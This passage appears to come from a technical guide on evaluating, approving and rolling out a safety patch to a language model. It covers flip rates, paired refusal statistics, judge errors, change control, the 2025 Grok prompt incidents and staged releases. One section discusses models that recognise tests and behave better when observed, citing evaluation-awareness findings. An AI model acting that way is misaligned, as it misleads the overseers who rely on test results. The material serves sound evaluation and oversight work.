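
If a provider could predict flips, it could send the risky requests to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signs compared the two versions. For example, likelihood drift measures how much more probable a text is under one version than under the other.

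Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old version had answered correctly. A provider usually can't identify those questions in live use, and across all questions confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63.

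Signals that compared the two versions helped more often on code and harder mathematics, though not for every update. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely improved on the best single one.

Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback system that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. Sending a random 10% instead would repair about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a comparison signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal |
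|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama-3 to 3.1, MBPP (coding) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval (coding) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Falling back to the old version fixes some answers and spoils others, because the old version gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. Only the Gemma case showed a clear net gain, and 1.8 points on a 164-problem benchmark is about three problems. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing the results, so a provider would have to test its choice on new data.

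Fallback has another drawback for a safety patch, because the old version gives the unsafe answers. The medication-dose team could safely fall back only for requests unrelated to medicines. But if a filter can reliably identify those requests, the server can switch the adapter off for all of them without predicting flips.

### Counting changed outcomes

Many requests have no single correct answer, but a team can still record whether the model answers, refuses or asks for more information. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for changes in such outcomes:

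D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

For a request x, g_old(x) is the old version's outcome and g_new(x) is the new version's. D is the probability that the two outcomes differ, which a team estimates as the share of test requests whose outcome changed.

A patch is meant to change some outcomes, so a high D is not necessarily bad. Abbas and colleagues intend D to pick out the requests that someone should inspect. D can't detect a change within an outcome. If the old version gives a safe dose and the new one gives a dangerous dose, both count as answers and D stays the same, so the team has to check the doses separately.

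### A paired comparison of refusals

Suppose that the medication-dose team runs both versions on 5,000 harmless prompts. These invented results show what happened to each prompt.

| | Patched version answers | Patched version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| September version answers | 4,780 | 70 |
| September version refuses | 30 | 120 |

Refusals rise from 150 to 190 of the 5,000 prompts (3.0% to 3.8%). The drift statistic D is 2%, because 100 outcomes changed. Of the 4,850 prompts that the September version answered, the patched version refuses 70, a negative flip rate of 1.4%.

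The team can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, to check whether the rise could be due to chance. The test ignores the 4,900 prompts with the same outcome under both versions. If the patch had no overall effect on refusals, each of the other 100 prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would then occur less than once in 10,000 trials, so the patch almost certainly increased refusals.

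The team also needs to know how large the increase might be. With b new refusals, c new answers and n prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the change is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is 70, c is 30 and n is 5,000, so the estimated rise is 0.8 points, plus or minus 0.4. The true rise is probably between 0.4 and 1.2 points. If the team had treated the results as coming from two separate sets of prompts, the interval would have been about 0.1 to 1.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval because most prompts get the same outcome from both versions.

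#### Applying a margin

A clear increase can still be small enough to accept. Before the test, the team sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening that reviewers will accept. If the margin is 1 point, the patch passes only when the whole interval lies below 1. This patch fails even though its estimated increase of 0.8 is below the margin, because the interval reaches 1.2 and the data do not rule out an unacceptable rise.

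Testing more prompts could settle the question. If the same rates held, the team would need about 19,000 prompts for the top of the interval to fall just below 1 point. It would need about 39,000 for an 80% chance of passing if the true rise is 0.8 points. Improving the patch might take less work than running a test that large.

The result also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 prompts concern medicines, and that they include 60 of the 70 new refusals and 20 of the 30 new answers. The refusal rate then rises by 2 percentage points for questions about medicines and stays the same for everything else. A team could shrink the overall rise by adding questions on a topic where the rate doesn't change, such as cooking. It should therefore set a separate margin for each important group before it sees any results.

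### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that the patched model gives no unsafe dose in 3,000 independent trials. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a patched model gives no unsafe answers in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate of unsafe answers is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. If users asked the model 200,000 dosage questions a week, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 200 unsafe answers a week.

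The team's original test set has only 500 dosage questions. Even if the model answered all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical if a pharmacist has to check every answer. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test, so a perfect score on adult doses would not show how often the model fails on doses for children.

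### Repeated samples

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one sample can miss a fault. If a model recommends an unsafe dose in one in ten answers to a question, ten samples will miss the fault 35% of the time. The team should therefore run the prompt that produced the reported failure, and its closest paraphrases, many times. Domingues and colleagues take ten samples for every open-ended prompt.

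But ten answers to one question reveal less than single answers to ten different questions. If answers to the same prompt tend to agree, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number of samples per prompt, and ρ measures how strongly answers to the same prompt agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Ten samples from each of 300 questions make 3,000 answers. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 545 independent trials, and the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

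Published intervals sometimes treat repeated trials of the same prompt as independent. *RefusalBench* reports a refusal rate of 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 on benign biology prompts, with an interval of 81.9% to 96.4%. That interval assumes 60 independent answers, but the answers came from 12 prompts with five trials each. If the model had either refused or answered consistently across all five trials of each prompt, the interval would run from about 65% to 99%.

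Random variation also causes flips unrelated to the patch. As in model diffing, the team can measure this noise by comparing two runs of the September version. If the two runs differ on 50 prompts, 25 in each direction, perhaps half of the 100 changes in the main comparison are noise. The net rise of 40 refusals would remain, because random changes tend to cancel out. The negative flip rate needs more caution, since noise can only increase it. Sheng and Lu took one answer from each version at temperature zero, and rounding could have caused a few of their flips.

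### Many tests at once

If a team tests 20 groups of prompts at the usual 5% threshold and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the team would flag a group only if a difference at least as large as the one observed had less than a 0.25% probability of occurring by chance.

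Requiring a patch to pass the margin for all 20 groups makes it harder for a good patch to get through, but no easier for a bad one. If a good patch has a 90% chance of passing each margin, and the results are independent, it has a 12% chance of passing them all. Larger samples raise that chance. The team can also decide in advance to retest, once and with new prompts, any group that fails narrowly. If it instead repeats a failed test until the patch passes, a bad patch will eventually get through.

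Choosing between several candidates causes a related error. If the team trains ten equally good adapters and picks the one with the fewest refusals on the same 5,000 prompts, its score will be partly luck. With the margin of error from the example above, its rise in refusals would look about 0.3 points smaller than it is. A fresh set of prompts, used only for the final candidate, removes this bias.

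### Errors by the judge

No team can read every answer, so a language model usually judges which ones count as refusals or unsafe advice. If this judge makes the same errors on both versions, the comparison suffers only limited damage, but different errors can reverse the result. Suppose the patched model often recommends a pharmacist before answering the question, and the judge wrongly labels 2% of its answers as refusals but only 1% of the September version's. The measured gap in refusal rates then grows by nearly a percentage point, which is more than the whole 0.8-point rise in the example.

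Paired results make this easier to check. Pharmacists or other staff can read all 100 pairs in which the outcome changed, plus a random sample of the 4,900 in which it didn't. They should not know which version produced which answer. The sample is needed because the judge may have missed real changes as well as reported changes that aren't real.

Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different model families. They measure the change between versions separately for each judge, then average the two results, so that one judge's stricter scale doesn't distort the comparison. They also vary the score thresholds for misalignment and incoherence and check whether the ranking of the models changes. A team testing a patch should likewise check whether the final decision depends on the threshold, and tell reviewers if the patch passes at one reasonable threshold but fails at another.

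### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model had internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

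Comparing two versions on the same prompts removes the effect of test recognition only if both versions recognise the tests equally often and change their behaviour in the same way when they do. A patch can alter either of these. If most of the training examples look like neat exam questions, the patched model may learn to be careful only with prompts like those and still respond carelessly to a hurried message from a parent.

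A patched model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this, the team can write each dosage question in two styles, one like a test item and one like a real message with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. If the patch works much better on the test-like version, the main result is probably too optimistic. Real user messages, with personal details removed, make better test prompts than invented ones. Neither method rules out the problem, because a model may recognise a test without any visible sign.

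### Keeping the tests useful

A test suite has to stay the same long enough to allow comparisons. Hossain and colleagues create their test inputs once, record the hashes and reuse the inputs for every version. If the judge also stays the same, any difference in the results comes from the model or the serving stack.

But fixed tests become less useful over time. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test, so the test can no longer show an improvement. It could still reveal a large increase in refusals, but it may miss a small one if all the requests are so clearly harmless that no recent model would refuse them. Adding requests closer to the boundary of what the model should decline would make the test sensitive again.

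When a provider changes a test, it has to run the old version of the model on the new test, because a model could score lower on it without behaving any worse. For example, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test of influence operations with one that has 16 scenarios, ten conversations per scenario, and stricter grading, which now counts partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure.

Test questions can also leak into training. A user's report might go into both the test suite and the next set of training examples, or a developer might write training questions by paraphrasing the tests. The patched model would then score well on questions that match or closely resemble its training examples. The medication-dose team should keep each report and all its paraphrases together, either in training or in testing, and search for near-copies across the two sets before each training run.

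Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of prompts, to check whether old faults have returned, and on a fresh set drawn from recent requests, to check whether the model can handle questions the team has not seen. If the patched model does well on the permanent set but badly on the fresh one, the team should suspect a leak or a change in what users ask, and compare the two sets before trusting either score.

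## Reviewing and approving a patch, including in an emergency

The medication-dose team's first adapter fails one of the team's own limits, because the true rise in refusals could be as large as 1.2 points and the margin was 1. The diff report also has two unexplained rows, one of them about parents who ask what "twice daily" means. The people who trained the adapter are badly placed to decide whether to send the patch back, accept it anyway, or wait for more data, because they have spent weeks on it and want it to work.

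Software companies handle such decisions through change management, the rules about who may alter a running system and how. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's engineers estimate that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages.

### Records, reviewers and permissions

NIST, the US standards agency, lists the basic controls in its security catalogue, SP 800-53. Under these controls, an organisation decides which types of change need review, checks each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, records the decision, and makes only the changes it has approved. It also limits who can alter the system, and can require two people to authorise changes to sensitive parts.

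The central document is the change record. In the invented example, one record covers two adapters. The reviewers reject the first, dose-1. The team then expands the training data with answers to questions about labels and trains the second, dose-2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | CR-0387 |
| Fault | Unsafe doses in 60 of 500 test answers |
| Change | Rank-16 adapter on the September snapshot, nothing else |
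| Intended effects | Fewer unsafe doses; more questions about age, weight and other medicines |
| First candidate | dose-1, root hash 91d4…c07e. Rejected: refusals up 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.2) against a margin of 1 |
| Second candidate | dose-2, root hash 38af…d215. Refusals up 0.3 points (0.1 to 0.5) on 10,000 new harmless prompts |
| Remaining fault | Unsafe doses in 6 of 500 new test answers, all for people who take several medicines |
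| Author | The engineer who trained the adapter |
| Reviewers | An engineer from another team; a pharmacist who wrote none of the training answers |
| How to undo it | Unload the adapter, which restores root hash 7c1e…a94d |
| Decision | dose-2 approved for a limited trial |

Reviewers need to know how many attempts the team made in order to judge the best one, so the rejected candidate stays in the record.

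Separation of duties means that nobody can approve their own change. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a long-running research programme on software delivery, review by a colleague satisfies this requirement. When the patch is an adapter, the colleague has to check the evidence by rerunning some of the tests, reading pairs of answers, and confirming that the team set its margins before seeing the results.

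Software should enforce the review rule, because a written rule alone is weak. The release system should block the public alias from pointing to any root hash that a second person has not approved. The approval applies to the hash, so swapping a file afterwards invalidates the approval. Large developers already have some of these controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased model weights, though there it is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access.

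Most companies also have more than one route to approval. A pre-approved change follows a procedure that reviewers accepted earlier. A normal change gets its own review, and an emergency change goes out quickly and gets most of its review afterwards. For the medication-dose team, adding a misspelt medicine name to a filter's word list could be pre-approved, a new adapter would take the normal route, and a stopgap line in the system prompt might take the emergency one.

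### What went wrong with Grok in 2025

Changes to xAI's chatbot Grok caused three public incidents in 2025. None involved a safety patch, and xAI blamed each one on instructions or code surrounding the model, so the incidents are better evidence about permissions to make changes than about reviewing changes to model weights.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the edit, or at least forced the employee to convince a reviewer.

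The next incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok account on X so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one where a user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. This was the second unauthorised change the company had acknowledged, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

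xAI did have a review process by then. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, says that the process "was circumvented in this incident". The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

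In May, the servers did not enforce approval of prompts. If they had loaded only prompts with an approved hash, the person would have needed an accomplice or control of the approval system to change the live prompt. An automatic alert to several people whenever the live prompt changed would have caught a change made by someone who controlled the approval system, and might have cut the response from hours to minutes.

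The July incident was different because a code update introduced the harmful instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before the Grok account's model and accidentally restored old instructions. These directed Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and described it as not afraid to offend politically correct people. Over the next 16 hours, Grok echoed extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the account's replies on the afternoon of 8 July. In its apology on 12 July, the company said that the underlying language model was not the cause, and that it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

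xAI's apology did not blame anyone for bypassing review. A second engineer could easily have approved the update, since a code change that revives old instructions doesn't look like a prompt edit. A better safeguard would be to have software assemble the full text that the model will receive, compare it with the last approved version, and stop the release if any instruction is new. Running a few hundred hostile posts through the complete system would probably have exposed the problem too.

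#### What a published prompt leaves out

The July incident happened less than two months after xAI began publishing its prompts. Publication lets outsiders examine the instructions given to Grok. On the first day of publication, Newsday quoted one: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." But the public sees only the files the company chooses to release, often after they have gone live, and cannot confirm that the servers use them.

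A prompt file can also contain variables, which are placeholders that software fills in for each request. One variable might insert the date, and another might insert a user's posts or a block of extra instructions. Someone reading the public file sees the variable's name but not the inserted text, so a change to that text would not show in the file. A change to the weights would not show there either, even if an employee had trained a political bias into an adapter.

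### Do approval boards prevent failures?

DORA's 2019 survey of software organisations found that external approval slowed delivery, and found no evidence that a more formal process went with a lower failure rate. These results weigh against responding to incidents like these by sending every change to a committee of senior people, often called a change advisory board. Forsgren, Humble and Kim had reached a similar result in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which concludes that approval by an outside body is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

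DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. A large release is more likely to contain a fault, and the fault is harder to find. Approvers far from the work may also not understand the changes.

Boards reject very few changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a study in which the UK's financial regulator examined about a million changes to live systems. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the boards approved changes without proper scrutiny or teams withdrew weak proposals before the meeting.

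High Scalability's other example is the Swedish bank Swedbank. The bank had documented its change controls, but its regulator found that none of its control mechanisms had been able to "capture the deviation" behind an outage. As at xAI in May 2025, written rules failed to stop the change. This is a better argument for enforcing the rules than for abolishing review.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with system availability in the firm's research, but sending all changes to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or failure rates. Forrester and DORA therefore agree that companies should match the amount of scrutiny to the risk.

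All these findings are correlations. A company with fragile systems may create a board because it has had many failures, which would make boards look less effective than they are. The findings also come from ordinary software, where a colleague can read the change and automated tests return results within minutes. A model patch can cause a rare fault that takes weeks to appear, and a reviewer may need a specialist, such as a pharmacist, to recognise it. These differences justify a slower and more specialised review than DORA recommends for code.

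The argument against large releases does apply to models. If the dosage adapter waited for a quarterly meeting and went out alongside a new router and a new system prompt, and refusals then rose, nobody could easily tell which of the three was the cause. The company in the example would do better to have two qualified reviewers decide within a few days. Senior managers could settle the trade-offs in advance, such as how many extra refusals the company will accept to get safer doses, which is close to the role DORA suggests for boards.

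### Agreeing on a change before making it

Regulators of medical devices have a way to approve a series of future changes at once. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan together with a device that uses AI. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application each time. The plan has three parts:

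- **The modifications.** The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make.
- **The modification protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update, according to the contents list of the FDA guidance.
- **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks.

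Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the assessment covers each change separately and all of them together. The combined assessment matters because small losses add up. If five updates each raised refusals by 0.9 points, refusals would rise by 4.5 points in total, even though each update could pass a 1-point margin against the previous version.

The medication-dose team could write a similar plan for later versions of its adapter. The one below is invented.

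| Part of the plan | What reviewers agree in advance |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the rank-16 adapter on new or corrected dosage answers, on the September snapshot only |
| Data | Two pharmacists agree on every answer; no question or paraphrase also appears in the tests |
| Training | Same code, rank and settings; at most three candidates, with one final test on fresh prompts |
| Safety limit | No more unsafe doses than the current version, overall or for children |
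| Refusal limit | The whole 95% interval for the rise lies below 1 point, for medicine questions and for everything else |
| Fixed comparison | Every update meets the refusal limit against the original September version as well as the current one |
| Unexpected effects | Any unexplained row in the diff report sends the update to normal review |
| Release | A small trial first, with automatic return to the previous version if unsafe doses increase |

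This plan would not cover a new base model or using the adapter together with a second patch, because either can cancel most of a patch's effect. A change in policy also needs its own review. If the company decided that the model should stop giving any doses for children, the pharmacists could write suitable training answers, but the decision would affect many parents and go beyond correcting wrong doses. The team also can't use the plan to loosen the plan's limits.

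A company that writes and approves its own plan lacks the outside regulator, an important part of the FDA's system. Medical devices also tend to have a narrow purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, so a manufacturer can list most of the ways an update might go wrong, which nobody can do for a general chatbot. The row on unexpected effects reduces this problem, but only for effects that the diff methods can detect.

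### An emergency route

DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. That is good advice for code, but pharmacists may need days to check an adapter's answers, so an emergency route for models should exclude new weights and allow only changes that people can read and quickly reverse. The following rules for the medication-dose company are invented.

| Question | Rule |
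|---|---|
| Who may act alone? | The safety engineer on call, but only to add a restriction or return to an approved version |
| What needs a second person first? | Any change that removes or weakens a safeguard |
| What may they change? | A prompt line, a filter rule, or the choice of an approved version |
| What must they test? | The reported question and ten paraphrases, five times each; 50 harmless label questions; 20 questions from each other safety area |
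| Who must know? | The whole safety team gets an automatic alert with the exact change and the reason |
| When does it expire? | After 72 hours |
| When is the full review? | It starts the next working day and ends before the change expires |

These tests can run within the hour, but they catch only large side effects. If the new prompt line made the model refuse 10% of label questions, testing 50 questions would reveal at least one refusal 99% of the time. If it made the model refuse 1%, the same 50 questions would produce no refusals about 60% of the time. The short expiry limits how long a missed problem can last.

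If the temporary dosage line disappeared after 72 hours, the model would start giving unsafe doses again, perhaps on a Sunday night. When a restriction reaches its expiry time, the system should therefore keep it in place, alert a named manager, and block the team's other releases until someone decides what to do about it. If a safeguard was loosened temporarily, the system should restore it automatically when the time runs out.

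An easy emergency route would also attract people who want to avoid review. Whoever edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. could have called the change urgent. These rules would not have let that person add a political instruction without someone else's approval, because it isn't a safety restriction. Software can't always tell the difference, so the alert is there for cases where someone misuses the label. The company should count how often staff use the emergency route, since frequent use would suggest that normal review is too slow.

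### The cost of waiting

Leaving a known fault in place also does harm, and a reviewer can compare the two risks roughly. Let R be the number of unsafe answers that a patch would prevent each day and d the number of days that review takes. Let p be the chance that the patch has a serious fault that review would catch, H the number of bad answers that fault would cause each day, and T the number of days before the company noticed it and reversed the patch. Review is worth the delay if

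p × H × T > R × d

Suppose users ask the hypothetical model 200,000 dosage questions a week and 0.5% of the answers are unsafe, compared with 12% on the team's deliberately difficult test. That is about 143 unsafe answers a day. A patch that prevents 90% of them would stop about 129 a day, so a five-day review would let through about 643. If p is 3%, H is 1,000 and T is 7, review would prevent an average of 210 bad answers, so a five-day review would do more harm than good under these assumptions.

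The result changes if a temporary prompt line already prevents 70% of the unsafe answers, because the patch would then prevent only about 29 more each day. Delaying the patch for five days of review would allow 143 more unsafe answers, fewer than the 210 the review avoids. The team should therefore release the prompt line at once and give the adapter a full review.

The formula gives all bad answers equal weight, but an overdose can kill a child, while an unnecessary refusal usually means a parent has to make a phone call. The team could weight the answers by severity, but p would still be largely a guess until the company had reviewed enough patches to know how often review finds a serious fault. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption the decision depends on. Here, if p were 10% instead of 3%, the five-day review would be worth the wait even without the stopgap.

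### What OpenAI has published about release review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for its models from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), outlines the document's three stages. In the first, the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in isolation. In the second, staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The third is public release. To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

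Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards against the most severe risks, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This partly separates duties, although the people who make the final decision also have commercial goals.

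These reviews have sometimes delayed models. Zico Kolter, the chair of the board committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

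Staff use has also exposed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The medication-dose company could likewise let its own staff use the patched model before the public does, though few of them would happen to ask about a child's dose.

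OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and gives early guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs. A full safety case would be excessive for one adapter. However, under its governance framework, OpenAI already writes down why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. The dosage team could do the same in a sentence or two of the change record, for example by stating that its approval lapses if the base model changes.

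#### Are small patches covered?

The three stages cover a model's progress from research to public release, so it is unclear whether a small patch to a model already in public use would trigger another stage review. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to meet legal requirements, deals with updates more directly. OpenAI will update a model's safety report if it has good reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model.

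The framework makes an exception when OpenAI considers a model "similarly safe or safer". The provider has to test a safety patch before it can know whether the patch qualifies, even though the patch is meant to make the model safer. That was also the aim of dose-1, which made the model refuse more harmless questions than the team would accept.

The framework also covers only severe risks in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Wrong doses that harm one family at a time fall outside this scope. A patch like the one in the example would therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's ordinary launch process, through which the company approved a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that it had to withdraw within days.

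## Releasing in stages and deciding whether to continue

The reviewers approved dose-2 only for a limited trial. The medication-dose team now has to decide who gets it first, how long to wait before adding more people, and what would make them stop the trial. The team chose or wrote every test prompt so far, but real users will ask about medicines in ways nobody on the team expected. A staged release limits how many users encounter a fault before someone finds it.

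### From staff to everyone

A staged release usually starts with employees, because they can describe problems precisely and the company can withdraw the new version without affecting customers. Employees tend to find broken features and obvious changes in tone, but they are too few and too unlike the public to find much else. If the invented company had 400 employees who each held ten conversations a day for five days, they would produce 20,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 would have a 67% chance of not appearing.

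The next stage is a shadow deployment, in which the patched model answers copies of real requests but users see only the old version's answers. The team learns how the patched model handles real questions without exposing users to its mistakes, though each request has to be processed twice. The team does not learn how users would react to the new answers. In a long conversation, the patched model also receives the old model's earlier replies instead of its own. By the user's tenth message, its input contains nine replies from the old model, so the test never covers a conversation shaped by the patched model's own replies. If the model uses tools, the team also has to stop the shadow copy from sending real emails or placing real orders.

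Replaying recorded requests, as OpenAI does with its staff's coding work, can serve a similar purpose before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on using such simulations to forecast misaligned behaviour. Replayed coding tasks are a suitable test for a coding agent but can't show how a model advises parents.

A canary release then gives the new version to a small share of users. The team should pick them at random, keep each user on one version, and log the version's root hash with every answer. It should compare these users with people using the old version in the same week, since a wave of winter flu could increase questions about children's doses under both versions. Some companies choose the first users by type instead. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it initially limited the model to businesses so that they could address security vulnerabilities,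 according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That gives defenders time to prepare before wider release, but businesses are a poor sample of the people who ask a chatbot about a sick child.

During a soak period, the team holds the release at a fixed size and changes nothing else, because some faults take time to appear. A model may relax a limit only late in a long conversation, and a complaint may take days to reach the right person. Full release comes last and produces by far the largest sample, so the team has to keep watching after everyone has the patch.

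### Running several versions at once

A shadow or canary release needs at least two versions running side by side. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's system for doing this with the filters it sells to protect language models from attacks. Every version of a filter is immutable, meaning that nobody changes it after release. Engineers add a new version beside the old ones and move customers over gradually. If something goes wrong, they send the customers' requests back to the old version, which is still running. Cisco typically keeps one version in production and another in shadow mode.

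The company treats two kinds of update differently. The first is a signature, a readable rule that matches a known pattern of text. Engineers run a new signature over all the prompts in the company's database and inspect every result that changed. They then test the signature with the complete filter and release it gradually to customers. Signatures have predictable effects, so this process can be quick.

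Trained detection models take days to weeks, because retraining can make a model block requests that it used to allow. Staff compare the new model with the old one on a chosen set of prompts, correct systematic errors, and run the new model in shadow mode before they move any customers. They decide whether to continue by looking at three changes:

- the false positive rate, or the share of harmless requests that the filter flags
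- recall, or the share of attacks that it catches
- the flag rate, or the share of all requests that it flags.

Swanda and colleagues say that production use has validated the platform, but they give no figures for faults caught or time saved. Their paper is good evidence that a company can run filters this way, but weak evidence of how well the approach works.

#### From filters to weights

The medication-dose team could copy much of this design, because its patch is a separate adapter. A server can hold one 16-gigabyte copy of the September model and attach the 17-megabyte adapter only to requests from canary users. If the team had merged the adapter, each version would need its own 16 gigabytes of memory. For a much larger model with merged or fully retrained weights, running two versions could occupy a lot of expensive hardware, so a provider would probably keep fewer versions running.

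Comparing versions is harder for a chat model than for a filter. A filter gives each prompt a score or a flag, so Cisco can reuse saved scores from unchanged components and identify exactly which results changed. With a chat model, the team has to rely on a judge and repeated samples instead.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect how a model behaves after a switch between versions. Suppose a canary user's chat begins with the patched model, which asks for the child's weight, and the team then withdraws the patch. The September model receives the earlier messages and may behave more carefully than it would in a new chat. Similarly, the patched model may behave less carefully when a user moves to it halfway through a conversation that already contains an unsafe dose. The team should record such conversations separately, or switch versions only when a new chat starts.

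Cisco's design protects customers from unwanted changes by letting them stay on a version they know. If the medication-dose company did the same, some developers might stay on the unpatched model for years, with the safety problem the patch was meant to fix. The company would need to set a date after which nobody can choose that version, while keeping a copy for emergencies.

### What a canary can miss

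Suppose that a service has 10 million conversations a day and a patch causes a serious harm once in every 50,000. These numbers are invented. After full release there would be 200 cases a day. A canary that covers a share s of the conversations would expect

λ = 10,000,000 × s / 50,000

cases a day, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−λ), where e is approximately 2.718.

| | 1% canary | 0.1% canary |
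|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected cases a day | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no cases in a day | 14% | 82% |
| Chance of no cases in a week | Less than one in a million | 25% |
| Chance of recognising no cases in a week, if staff recognise one in ten | 25% | 87% |

A one-day canary at 0.1% would therefore usually miss the harm. Running it longer helps as much as making it larger, because this calculation depends only on the total number of conversations.

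The last row is more realistic than the others because a case counts only if someone recognises it. A user who receives a dangerous dose may not know it is dangerous, and may never report it. If staff recognise one case in ten, a week at 1% gives no more warning than a week at 0.1% with perfect detection. To improve its chances of noticing a problem, the team would do better to have pharmacists read every dosage answer from the canary than to expose ten times as many people.

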